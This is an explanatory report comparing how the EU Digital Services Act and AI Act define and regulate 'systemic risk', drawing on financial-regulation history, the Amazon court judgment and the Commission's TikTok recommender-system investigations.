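# Dissemination harms and capability hazards in EU systemic-risk regulation

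## Two laws that use the same term

Two European Union regulations on digital technology use "systemic risk" as a legal term. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, applies the term to the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies it to the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under both laws, a fairly small number of companies must look for dangers to society in their own products, reduce them, and answer to the European Commission, the EU's executive, for the result.

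The dangers can look very different. Suppose that, a week before a national election, a few hundred accounts on a social network post that the polling date has moved. The network's recommender system, the software that selects what each user sees next, promotes the posts because people react to them, and within two days they have reached several million voters. The damage comes from the number of people who saw the posts and from the design that showed them the posts, since no single viewing does much damage.

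Now suppose that one person with little laboratory training wants to grow a dangerous pathogen, and an AI model helps them past the steps where an amateur would normally fail. The danger does not depend on anyone else seeing the conversation, or on the millions of other people who may be using the same model to draft emails.

In EU law, both are examples of systemic risk, the election posts under the DSA and the pathogen under the AI Act. This report calls the first a *dissemination harm*, which arises because content or a design feature reaches many people through a service. It calls the second a *capability hazard*, which arises from what a model can do or help someone do, even if few people use it that way. These terms appear in neither regulation, and they do not fit the two laws perfectly, since the AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions a model's "reach" as well as its capabilities.

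The two also call for different measurements. The natural measure of a dissemination harm is prevalence, the share of content, views or users it affects in a given period. For a capability hazard, it is uplift, or how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm.

### Who the laws cover

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) governs intermediaries, which are companies that carry or store information supplied by others, such as internet access providers and web hosts. It defines a narrower class, the online platform, as a host that also disseminates its users' material to the public at their request. "To the public" means to a potentially unlimited number of people, whether or not any of them look. An open post on a social network qualifies, but a post in a group whose administrator chooses the members does not. Supplying the storage behind someone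 else's website does not by itself make a cloud company a platform. An online newspaper's comment section can also fall outside the definition if it is clearly a side feature of the news that the publisher edits.

The DSA also counts search engines as intermediaries and defines them as services that take a query on any subject and search, in principle, all websites. A chatbot that searches the web does not fit neatly into any of these categories, which is why it is unclear whether ChatGPT should be designated under the DSA.

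The systemic-risk duties can matter even when the material is lawful. Under the DSA, illegal content is information that breaks EU law or the law of a member state, so whether a false claim about polling day is illegal may depend on the country. But the regulation's wider aim includes addressing the societal risks that disinformation and other content may create as they spread.

The AI Act's systemic-risk duties fall on the developer of a model. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. An AI system is the working product built around a model, with an interface, filters and perhaps tools such as web search. The ChatGPT application, for example, is a system that runs on OpenAI's GPT models. If an insurer builds a claims assistant on another company's model, the model's developer has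 the systemic-risk duties and the insurer ordinarily does not, though other parts of the AI Act may apply to the assistant.

A developer cannot avoid those duties by keeping the model inside its own product. According to the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a provider places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and offers that system to others. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

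Both laws cover foreign companies. The DSA applies to services with a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users in a member state. A website does not meet this test just because people in the EU can open it. The current wording of Article 2 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established.

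The systemic-risk duties apply to only part of each group. They apply to a platform or search engine once the Commission designates it as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. They apply to a general-purpose model if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps.

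The DSA threshold counts users, including people who see content on a platform without having an account, whereas the AI Act threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model with a hundred users can therefore cross the AI Act threshold, while a social network with 40 million users stays below the DSA threshold whatever content it carries. Crossing the AI Act threshold creates only a presumption, so a provider can argue that its model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risks if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can change the threshold as technology changes, but Holistic AI's *Article 51*, a compliance firm's copy of the provision, reports no change to the text since its adoption.

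### What each law requires

Both laws require the companies they cover to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the rules surrounding those two steps differ.

| | DSA: very large platforms and search engines | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Assess systemic risks from the design, functioning and use of the service, at least once a year (Article 34) | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess systemic risks from its development, release or use (Article 55) |
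| Mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures (Article 35) | Mitigate the risks, including their sources (Article 55) |
| Outside check | Undergo an independent audit every year (Article 37) | No yearly audit in Article 55 |
| Incidents | No general duty in Articles 34, 35 or 37 to report incidents | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay (Article 55) |
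| Security | No separate duty in Articles 34, 35 or 37 | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack (Article 55) |
| Supervisor | European Commission | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Article 74) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

Article 34 of the DSA lists four groups of systemic risks: illegal content; fundamental rights; elections and public security; and public health, minors and gender-based violence. Companies must examine how their design choices affect each group. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism at the European University Institute, particularly highlights recommender and content moderation systems. For the false election posts, the network would have to consider why its software promoted them as well as whether its moderators removed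 them in time.

The audit under Article 37 ends in one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not doing so. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, together with its risk assessment and mitigation measures, though it may withhold confidential or security-sensitive passages. Researchers who pass a vetting procedure can also obtain platform data to study systemic risks.

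The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act centre on the model as a technical object. In adversarial testing, the provider or someone it hires deliberately tries to make the model do harmful things. In the pathogen case, a tester might pose as the amateur and see how far the model's help goes. The security duty matters because a thief who copies a trained model can run it without the filters and account bans that the developer maintains around its own product. Mitigation therefore depends partly on keeping the model from being stolen. The incident duty most resembles a DSA rule outside the systemic-risk articles, which requires any host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the police or judicial authorities.

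Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code for developers of general-purpose models. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to assess four kinds of risk in every case: loss of control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. Those that do not sign it must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

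The Commission supervises the systemic-risk duties under both laws. National authorities handle much of the rest of the DSA and the AI Act, but only the Commission has competence over general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, widened the Commission's role by giving its AI Office exclusive competence under the Act over AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one.

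The DSA allows larger fines than the AI Act for large companies, which may suggest that lawmakers regarded breaches of the DSA as more serious, but the AI Act allows larger fines for small companies. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €6 billion under the DSA and €3 billion under the AI Act. A young developer with a turnover of €100 million would face at most €6 million under the DSA but €15 million under the AI Act. The €15 million is a fixed sum, which matters because a company can train a very capable model before it earns much from it.

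### How the term reached the AI Act

The DSA came first. The European Parliament adopted its position in July 2022, and the regulation is dated 19 October 2022. The designated companies published their first risk assessments and audit reports in November 2024, so the public can already see how they understand dissemination harms.

The AI Act that the Commission proposed in 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. The proposal followed EU product-safety law. It sorted AI systems by use and placed most duties on the provider of the finished system, much as safety law places them on the manufacturer. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traces how this changed. Under the original text, the supplier of an underlying model only had to cooperate with the company that built on it. The Council, which represents the member states, settled its position on 6 December 2022,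 days after the launch of ChatGPT. Its position extended some requirements to general-purpose AI, but only for high-risk uses, and a developer could avoid them by excluding such uses in its terms. In June 2023 the Parliament went further and proposed duties for the models themselves.

On 8 December 2023, the negotiators reached a political agreement that included systemic risk as a new risk category for general-purpose models. Kutterer finds elements of the DSA in the compromise. One of the difficulties she lists is how the agreement aligns systemic risk with highly capable models, and she calls for more clarity on what makes such risks systemic.

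The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Code of Practice followed in July 2025, and the duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce these duties with fines until 2 August 2026, when its enforcement powers over models took effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI had entered into force a few days earlier, on 27 July. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe the legal effect of codes of practice as limited, since a signatory gains no presumption that it complies with the law. From 2 December 2026, providers of generative systems that were already on the market before August must mark their output as artificial.

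The shared term arguably reflects a shared idea. Both laws single out companies whose products could affect society as a whole, both protect broad interests such as public health and fundamental rights, and both let companies make the first judgement about risk, under Commission supervision. CMPF nonetheless finds only partial convergence, because the DSA leaves systemic risk undefined and ties it to the way platforms work, while the AI Act defines it in technical terms and places the duties upstream, on developers. The disagreement affects what a company must measure, what it must change and when it has done enough. It is unclear whether one legal concept can sensibly cover both a harm that grows with its audience and a danger that a single user can cause.

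## What "systemic" meant before these laws

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it refers to the danger that one institution's failure will spread to others until the financial system can no longer move payments and supply credit. The EU legislated against this danger long before it regulated social networks or AI models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) recount in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that a 1998 directive aimed to reduce systemic risk in the systems that settle payments and securities trades.

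### How a bank run spreads

A bank lends out most of its customers' deposits and often keeps less than 5% of them as cash (Schwarcz, *Systemic Risk*, 2008). Suppose that Bank A loses money on property loans and its customers hear about it. The bank can pay only those who withdraw first, so every customer has a reason to hurry, even those who think the bank is basically sound. Within days Bank A runs out of cash and defaults, but the damage may stop with that one bank.

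One bank's failure can spread because banks lend to one another. If Bank A owes Bank B €100 million and can repay only €60 million, Bank B loses €40 million. Bank B survives, and the losses stop there, if it has €50 million of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. With only €30 million, it is insolvent and may default on what it owes Bank C. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) describes a less direct route, through panic. After Bank A fails, people withdraw their money from banks with similar loans while they work out which ones are safe. Bank D can then run short of cash even though Bank A owed it nothing.

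Economists disagree about how often this happens. During the Great Depression, about 2,000 American banks failed each year from 1930 to 1933, and many companies that could no longer get cash went bankrupt. Schwarcz cites one study that attributes between a third and a half of the bank failures to contagion and cash shortages, and another that finds most of the banks failed because of their own weaknesses.

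Kaufman and Scott doubt that one bank's failure often topples healthy ones. When Continental Illinois, then the seventh-largest bank in the United States, failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits in it or had lent it money. The government protected all the creditors, but congressional staff calculated that even a loss of 60 cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, would have made only 27 of those banks insolvent. But Kaufman and Scott were writing five years before the 2008 financial crisis, which is now the standard example of systemic risk.

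### Competing definitions

Kaufman and Scott define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". The evidence for such a breakdown is that most of the parts fail together. Many later writers quote this definition, but it is very broad. Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Things are different today* that the bankruptcy of a single firm and the lighting of a match both fit it, since in each case a whole system breaks down along with most of its parts.

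Schwarcz defines systemic risk more narrowly, as the risk that an economic shock, such as the failure of a market or an institution, sets off a chain of further failures or of heavy losses among financial institutions and makes capital more expensive or harder to obtain. This definition excludes ordinary downturns, even those that hurt almost everyone in the market, and Schwarcz warns against using the term as a political label for any large financial failure. He argues for regulation because a firm bears only part of the damage that its collapse would cause, and so has too little reason to limit its own risks without it.

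EU financial law has its own definition of systemic risk, in Article 2(c) of the 2010 regulation on the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. The 2010 wording, which Hacker and colleagues quote, defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy. This definition doesn't require a chain of failures, so one large shock would be enough if its effects reached far beyond finance.

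The International Monetary Fund and two other international financial bodies adopted a similar definition in 2009. Renn and colleagues object that it gives no way to tell which consequences are "serious" or which events could cause them. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the Stanford economist John Taylor found the term as "vague and amorphous" as when Kaufman and Scott wrote about it six years earlier.

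These disputes suggest that systemic risk is not well defined in finance, although Hacker and colleagues say it is. In a small example of the confusion, they credit Schwarcz with a definition about cumulative losses along a chain of institutions that Kaufman wrote. Schwarcz quoted it to show that existing definitions were inconsistent. The lawmakers who put "systemic risk" into the DSA and the AI Act were therefore not adopting a settled concept.

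### From banks to society

The term had also spread beyond finance by then. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003) applies it to risks that affect "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport and telecommunications. The report covers natural disasters, industrial accidents, infectious diseases, terrorism and food safety, but largely leaves out financial markets. It excludes car accidents because each one has only an isolated effect on society.

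On this view, a single catastrophic event can be systemic if it severely damages a vital system, whether or not it sets off a chain reaction. The OECD lists the Ebola virus, the sarin gas attack in Japan and computer viruses that disrupt critical infrastructure among the disasters that prompted its work. Developers now assess biological, chemical and cyber dangers under the AI Act's Code of Practice, but these dangers thus already counted as systemic in this wider sense twenty years earlier.

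The wider sense is even harder to define than the financial one. Renn and colleagues ask how large the impact must be, how many people make up a "society", and how much they must depend on a system before damage to it counts, but see no plausible way to answer. They prefer to start from accepted examples, such as the 2008 crisis and climate change, and they describe systemic risks as global, highly interconnected, prone to sudden tipping points and uncertain in their outcome. A false polling date that circulates in one member state would be hard to classify as systemic on this description, because its effects are not global.

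The move from banks to society also changes how a regulated company causes damage. A bank endangers others by failing, and its failure spreads through connections inside the financial system. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, contrasts this with general-purpose AI, where much of the risk comes from how a model interacts with the society around it. The same is true of platforms. A social network can spread election falsehoods while working as its engineers intended and making a good profit, so a regulator that looked only for companies in trouble would miss the harm.

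### Four meanings of the word

The definitions above combine at least four properties. A harm may affect a large part of the population or the economy. It may cascade, with each failure causing the next. It may damage a shared institution, such as a payment system or an election whose result people accept, beyond what each person loses. And it may be hard to reverse.

A harm can have one of these properties without the others. If a shop sells a dangerous toy to a million households, the harm is large, but one child's injury does not cause another's. The table applies the four meanings to a bank run and three other cases.

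| Case | Large in scale | Cascading | Damages a shared institution | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | Only if it spreads beyond the first bank | Yes, through debts between banks and through panic | Yes, if payments or credit stop | Partly: deposits may return, but bankrupt firms may not |
| Widespread election falsehoods | Yes, if they reach millions of voters | Weakly: users share the posts, but one lost vote does not cause another | Yes, if they distort the vote or destroy trust in it | Partly: corrections may come before the vote, but rerunning it is difficult |
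| Released pathogen | Yes, if it passes easily between people | Yes, from person to person | Indirectly, for example if hospitals stop coping | Yes: deaths are permanent, and nobody can recall the pathogen |
| Self-spreading cyberattack | Yes, if many computers share the same flaw | Yes, from machine to machine | Only if it hits systems such as hospitals or payment networks | Often not, if the owners have backups |

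The two digital cases, the election falsehoods and the cyberattack, are systemic for different reasons. The falsehoods qualify mainly because they reach so many people and can damage an election. A recommender system may show the same post to millions of voters at once. That looks more like what Kaufman and Scott call a "big" shock, which hits most of the system at nearly the same time, than like a chain of bank failures. They regard this as a distinct use of "systemic" that doesn't specify how the damage spreads, or whether it spreads at all.

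The cyberattack is much closer to the bank run. Each infected computer attacks others, much as each defaulting bank endangers its creditors, and a computer without the flaw stops the chain as a bank with enough capital does. But if the attack reaches only home computers and their owners restore their files, no shared institution is harmed and most of the damage may be gone within weeks. The attack would then be systemic in the sense closest to finance but would do less lasting harm than the election posts.

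The pathogen fits three of the four meanings well. However, its cascade takes place among people after the release, and the AI model that helped to make it plays no part in the spread. Unlike a bank, which is itself a link in the chain of failures, the model's developer acts before the chain begins. If the attacker used the model to make a toxic chemical instead, there would be no comparable cascade, because the chemical would not multiply or pass from one victim to the next, although the model's help might be just as important.

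Hacker and colleagues propose four criteria for systemic risk in AI and platforms that come close to these meanings:

- the scale and scope of the expected damage;
- collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals;
- the possibility that the harm is irreversible;
- complexity, including connections that let failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

They illustrate the criteria with a case in which ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. This seriously harmed him, but they would not call the harm systemic if such errors remained rare. They consider false output systemic when there is so much of it that people stop trusting shared sources of information, including evidence in court. They reach a similar conclusion about large-scale discrimination and environmental damage, and therefore find the AI Act's definition too narrow.

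Some of the criteria have less support in the earlier literature than others. Hacker and colleagues derive them from definitions in several fields and list seven of these definitions in an appendix. Most of the seven refer to cascades, chains or the breakdown of a whole system, but none mentions irreversibility. Even in a banking panic, Kaufman and Scott expect some of the money to return to sound banks once depositors have worked out which banks are sound. Irreversibility may be a good reason to worry more about a risk without being part of what "systemic" has usually meant. The criteria also include no rule for a risk that meets only two or three of them, as the election posts might.

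### The Amazon judgment

Amazon relied on the financial meaning of "systemic" in court. On 25 April 2023, the Commission designated its online shop, Amazon Store, as a very large online platform. Amazon did not dispute that the shop had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation, partly on the ground that marketplaces cannot create systemic risks. Amazon argued that banks form a system because their businesses are interconnected, whereas online marketplaces do not depend on one another and there is no contagion between them.

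The General Court of the European Union rejected this argument when it dismissed Amazon's case on 19 November 2025 (*Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission*, Case T-367/23, 2025; announced the same day by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025). It held that the DSA aims to mitigate risks to "society as a whole" that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, not risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a "system". It therefore makes no difference that marketplaces are independent of one another.

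Of the four meanings, the General Court relied on scale and treated cascading as unnecessary. It applied the same reasoning to unsafe goods when Amazon claimed that dangerous products do not "spread" faster on a large platform. The Court replied that Amazon had offered no evidence for this, and that having more users in any case increases the number of people who can obtain the products. Amazon also argued that the advertisements and comments on its site mostly concern products, and so pose no risk to democratic debate. The Court noted that Amazon's own advertising terms prohibited political and election-related material, and that Amazon did not deny that users could post such content.

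The General Court was more cautious about whether large marketplaces pose these risks, asking only whether the lawmakers had made a manifest error and finding none. It answered the finance argument more firmly because there it was interpreting the aim of the regulation. The judgment may not be final, since European Newsroom reported that an Amazon spokesperson said the company intended to appeal to the Court of Justice.

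Lawyers disagree about how far the comparison with finance still holds. The DSA Observatory, a research group that follows the regulation, reads the judgment as breaking with the financial model and giving systemic risk its own meaning under the DSA. Stanescu (2026), whose work the Observatory had criticised, replied in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, a 28 May post on the blog EU Law Analysis. He argues that the Court rejected only one application of the analogy, the claim that a risk must arise within an interconnected system, and that the method of supervision still resembles financial regulation. Both regimes place heavier duties on companies whose size makes them dangerous and require action before harm occurs, and the courts give lawmakers wide discretion in both.

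Stanescu is right that the Court did not reject these similarities, and he accepts that interconnectedness is no longer a necessary part of the DSA's concept. But the similarities he lists concern which companies are supervised, when they must act and how strictly judges review the rules. They do not help a platform decide whether a particular harm is systemic. For that it must use the list in Article 34, which may or may not be exhaustive. Hacker and colleagues treat it as open to additions, the Observatory infers from the judgment that it is closed, and Stanescu thinks the Court left the question undecided. If the list is closed, a harm that fits none of its four groups falls outside the duty to assess systemic risks, however many people it affects.

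## Harms that arise from spread

Article 34(1) of the final DSA text (Council of the European Union, 2022) directs very large platforms and search engines to look for systemic risk in the design of their service, its functioning and the use people make of it, but does not define the term. Autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, is a design feature. A moderation filter that catches threats in English but misses the same threats in Bulgarian is a failure of functioning. Campaigners who run thousands of fake accounts create risk through use.

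A dissemination harm becomes more severe as the service shows the content to more people. Suppose that one in 200 people who see a post with a false polling date misses the vote. If a thousand people see the post, five will miss the vote, and if five million see it, 25,000 will. The recommender system can cause that increase by showing the same post to more people.

The DSA is less strict about numbers. Under Recital 79, one of the numbered explanations before the articles, companies should consider how severe and how probable each risk is. To judge severity, they could consider whether the harm could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the earlier situation. A harm to fairly few people can therefore still be severe under the DSA if it cannot be undone.

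### The four categories

Companies must assess four categories of systemic risk, which recitals 80 to 83 illustrate. They are easiest to understand through examples:

- Illegal content: someone posts unlawful hate speech, and an account with millions of followers shares it. The company must assess this risk whether or not the post also breaks its own terms.
- Fundamental rights: a group sends a platform hundreds of false complaints about a journalist until it removes her posts. Recital 81 gives abusive complaints as one way of silencing speech.
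- Civic discourse, elections and public security: accounts work together to push a candidate into voters' feeds. After Romania's presidential vote of 24 November 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into whether TikTok had managed such risks, as Gazeta de Cluj's *Comisia Europeană investighează TikTok pentru încălcarea legii privind serviciile digitale* reported.
- Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being: a coordinated campaign spreads false claims about a vaccine.

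The categories overlap. A video that harms teenagers may fall under both the second, which includes the rights of the child, and the fourth, which includes the protection of minors. The journalist's case also does not fit the idea of harm from spread, since she suffers because the public no longer sees her posts.

Article 34(2) lists five features of a service that may influence these risks. In the vaccine campaign, the recommender system may promote the false claims, and the moderators may not understand the language. The terms and conditions may allow the claims or go unenforced. The advertising system may let someone pay to show the claims to worried parents, and the company's data practices may identify those parents. The company must also consider manipulation through bots and fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. It must assess all this every year and before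 it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 34(2) refers to rapid and wide dissemination only for material that is illegal or breaks the company's terms. Recital 84 fills much of this gap by saying that companies should also focus on lawful information that contributes to systemic risks. Part of the concern, according to Recital 79, is that companies generally design these services to benefit business models that often depend on advertising. *Cross-cutting Issues for DSA Systemic Risk Management* (2024), a study from the Brussels research centre CERRE, found that 95% of the designated services earned money from advertising, although most had other income too.

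### How one lawful video does harm

Suppose a woman uploads a "what I eat in a day" video to a video app, and all her meals in it are very small. The video is lawful and breaks none of the app's rules, so the moderators leave it up. It joins a huge pool of material that nobody has vetted. Lecture slides from the LSE (2023) call recommendation from such a pool "open recommending", as opposed to "curated recommending", in which a newspaper or streaming service recommends its own editorial content. According to the slides, the DSA regulates only open recommending.

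The recommender system now ranks the video separately for each user. In a simple version, it estimates how likely the user is to finish each available video and shows the one with the highest estimate. For a 15-year-old girl who watched two diet videos yesterday, the system might estimate an 80% chance that she will finish the new one, against 50% for a football clip and 40% for a guitar lesson, so it shows her the diet video. When she finishes it, the system treats this as a sign of interest and raises its estimate for the next diet video to 85%.

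These numbers are invented, but the European Commission's notice of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes the same loop. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it TikTok's feed recommends. The first video alone would probably have done the girl little harm, but after a few weeks most of her feed may be about food and weight.

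The same thing can happen to many other people at once, each in a separate feed. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). If the loop seriously harmed only one in a thousand of them, that would be 170,000 people.

| Step | What users do | What the service does |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The creator makes and posts the video | Stores it and checks it against the rules |
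| Ranking | Viewers supply signals by watching, liking and sharing | Predicts engagement and orders each feed |
| Repeated exposure | The viewer keeps watching, or asks for something else | Selects similar videos and decides how much each signal counts |
| Aggregate effect | Many people watch, and some of them become ill or unhappy | Applies the same design to everyone |

Users contribute to the harm, since creators make the videos and viewers supply the signals used to recommend them. But only the company decides how much each signal counts. If a tap on "not interested" counted for more than a minute of viewing, the same viewer could behave in the same way and get a different feed. People also watch things they don't want more of, such as the aftermath of a car crash. Because Article 34 covers use as well as design, the company must assess the users' part too, but it can't treat their viewing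 as proof that they chose what the feed showed them.

The last step is the hardest to prove. *Governing platforms through corporate risk management* (Griffin, 2025) notes that scientists disagree about how platforms affect children's mental health, including basic questions of prevalence and causation. A girl may look for diet videos because she already has an eating disorder, so a link between viewing and illness would not show which came first.

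The spread may also continue beyond the first app, because creators often post the same video on several services and viewers use more than one. CERRE distinguishes three layers in which a harm can become systemic: a single service, a group of services with the same owner, and the network of services that share users and resources. Each company assesses only its own service, so it may miss a harm that is modest on each app but serious across all of them. CERRE therefore wants regulators and researchers to compare the assessments.

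### An image, a feed and a toy

A single image of child sexual abuse is not in itself a dissemination harm, because it is grave even if only one person ever sees it. The abuse harms the child before anyone uploads the image, although each viewing adds to the wrong.

The DSA is unclear about whether a single upload of child sexual abuse material is a systemic risk. Recital 80 includes such material in the first category of systemic risk, but suggests that the risk may be significant where access can spread "rapidly and widely". Article 34(1) refers to the dissemination of illegal content without that condition. The most sensible reading is that one upload is a matter for the moderators and the police, while the company's risk assessment should cover, for example, whether its search suggestions lead people to such images.

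Addictive design can do harm whatever the videos contain. A boy who watches football clips until three in the morning loses sleep even if every clip is harmless. Recital 83 covers this case, since it mentions interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), a notice of 6 February, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender system constantly reward users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and may lead to compulsive behaviour. The Commission criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsion in its risk assessment, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It also doubts TikTok's existing safeguards, because users can easily dismiss the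 screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls.

At the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. The figure alone doesn't establish that these children want to stop and cannot. To show that, the Commission relies on its review of scientific research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. TikTok told reporters that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Gizmodo's *EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*.

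In November, the Commission turned to the "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed shows a user more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The content matters here, but only when repeated. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately focused on videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. Officials argued that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage when a young or vulnerable person sees hundreds or thousands of them.

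TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission's preliminary view is that it neither analysed them properly nor did enough about them. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* attributes this to the algorithm giving more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less. The Commission therefore suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal.

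TikTok rejects these findings too. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes the company calling the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Officials told reporters that they had enough information without the exact algorithm. Both sets of findings are preliminary, and TikTok can contest them before any final decision.

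In both TikTok cases, the harm to one user depends on how much that user watches. The boy who loses sleep would be harmed just as much if TikTok had a thousand users instead of 170 million. A larger audience means that addictive design harms more people, each separately, whereas election falsehoods need a large audience to do harm at all.

Unsafe products fit ordinary ideas about harmful content even less well. If a child swallows a loose battery from a toy sold on an online marketplace, the toy causes the injury, and the listing only helped the buyer find it. Recital 80 still includes the sale of dangerous and counterfeit products, and even illegally traded animals, in the first category. The General Court's reasoning about scale in the Amazon case also applies to the toy.

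The regime routinely covers marketplaces. CERRE finds seven types of service among the designated companies: online retail, app stores, online resources, adult services, search engines, social networks and video-sharing platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* reports that marketplaces themselves raised concerns about illegal and counterfeit cosmetics, toys and health remedies, some of which advertising had helped to promote. EUobserver's *TikTok and Meta breaching the DSA, EU Commission finds* mentions that the Commission had also announced preliminary findings against the marketplace Temu by October 2025.

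"Dissemination" therefore describes much of what the DSA regulates, but not all of it. The term fits viral hate speech and election falsehoods well. It fits addictive design and unsafe goods only in the loose sense that a feature or listing reaches many people through a service. It doesn't fit the silencing of a journalist or a platform's excessive collection of personal data. "Harm at scale through a service" would cover more of Article 34(1). But "dissemination" describes the mechanism that Article 34(2) emphasises well, since recommender systems, moderation, terms and advertising all help determine what people see.

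### The missing definition

One objection to Article 34 is that almost any social problem might qualify as a systemic risk, because the DSA never defines the term. Griffin compares the article's four categories to a list in a Jorge Luis Borges story that sorts animals into overlapping groups with no common principle. She struggles to think of a widely discussed problem with platforms that no one could frame as a fundamental rights issue. Article 34 names seven rights "in particular", so others may count as well. For instance, someone could argue that a marketplace that drives local shops out of business affects their freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects.

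Other terms have less basis in law. "Civic discourse" is not an established legal concept, and people disagree about what good civic discourse looks like. Griffin quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who sums up the list as risks to "everything we cherish". She adds that people cherish different things and understand them differently. She is partly concerned about power, because a vague duty lets companies interpret it first, and they have an interest in choosing a convenient interpretation.

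The early risk assessments give this objection some support. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) describes how Meta divided the Article 34 list into seven risks, added an eighth category for "deceptive and misleading" material and identified 19 problem areas. Another company could reasonably divide the list differently, which would make the two companies' results hard to compare. CERRE recommends common definitions of the core concepts in each category. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which must comply with the rules, supported its project, as did regulators.

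Independent experts face the same problem. For *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024), AlgorithmWatch collected more than 30 real cases that might point to systemic risks. It selected seven as "grey area" cases and asked outside experts for arguments on both sides.

Defenders of the list can reply that it adapts to new problems. Article 34 doesn't mention generative AI, but EU regulators' first annual report on systemic risks already covers its effects on platforms, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. Griffin accepts that the idea of risk is useful partly because its ambiguity lets people with different goals and methods work together. She also lists several ways to clarify the duties without amending the DSA, including Commission guidance, codes of conduct and auditing standards. A closed definition from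 2022 might have missed the rabbit-hole effect, or at least given TikTok more room to argue that the effect wasn't covered.

This reply is convincing about the subjects on the list but less so about the word "systemic". Lawmakers could have kept four broad categories and still said how widespread or severe a harm must be. Recital 79 lists considerations but sets no threshold, and the 45-million-user figure determines which services the DSA covers, not which of their effects are systemic. A company that finds a harmful loop in 0.1% of its feeds can't tell from Article 34 whether that counts as a systemic risk.

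For now, the Commission is filling the gap case by case, and its cases may lead to more precise rules. In September 2026 it proposed a KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Martin reports that officials told reporters the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. The Commission could meanwhile fine TikTok over the design of a feed that ranks videos by engagement, which the DSA does not specifically prohibit.

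## Hazards that arise from what a model can do

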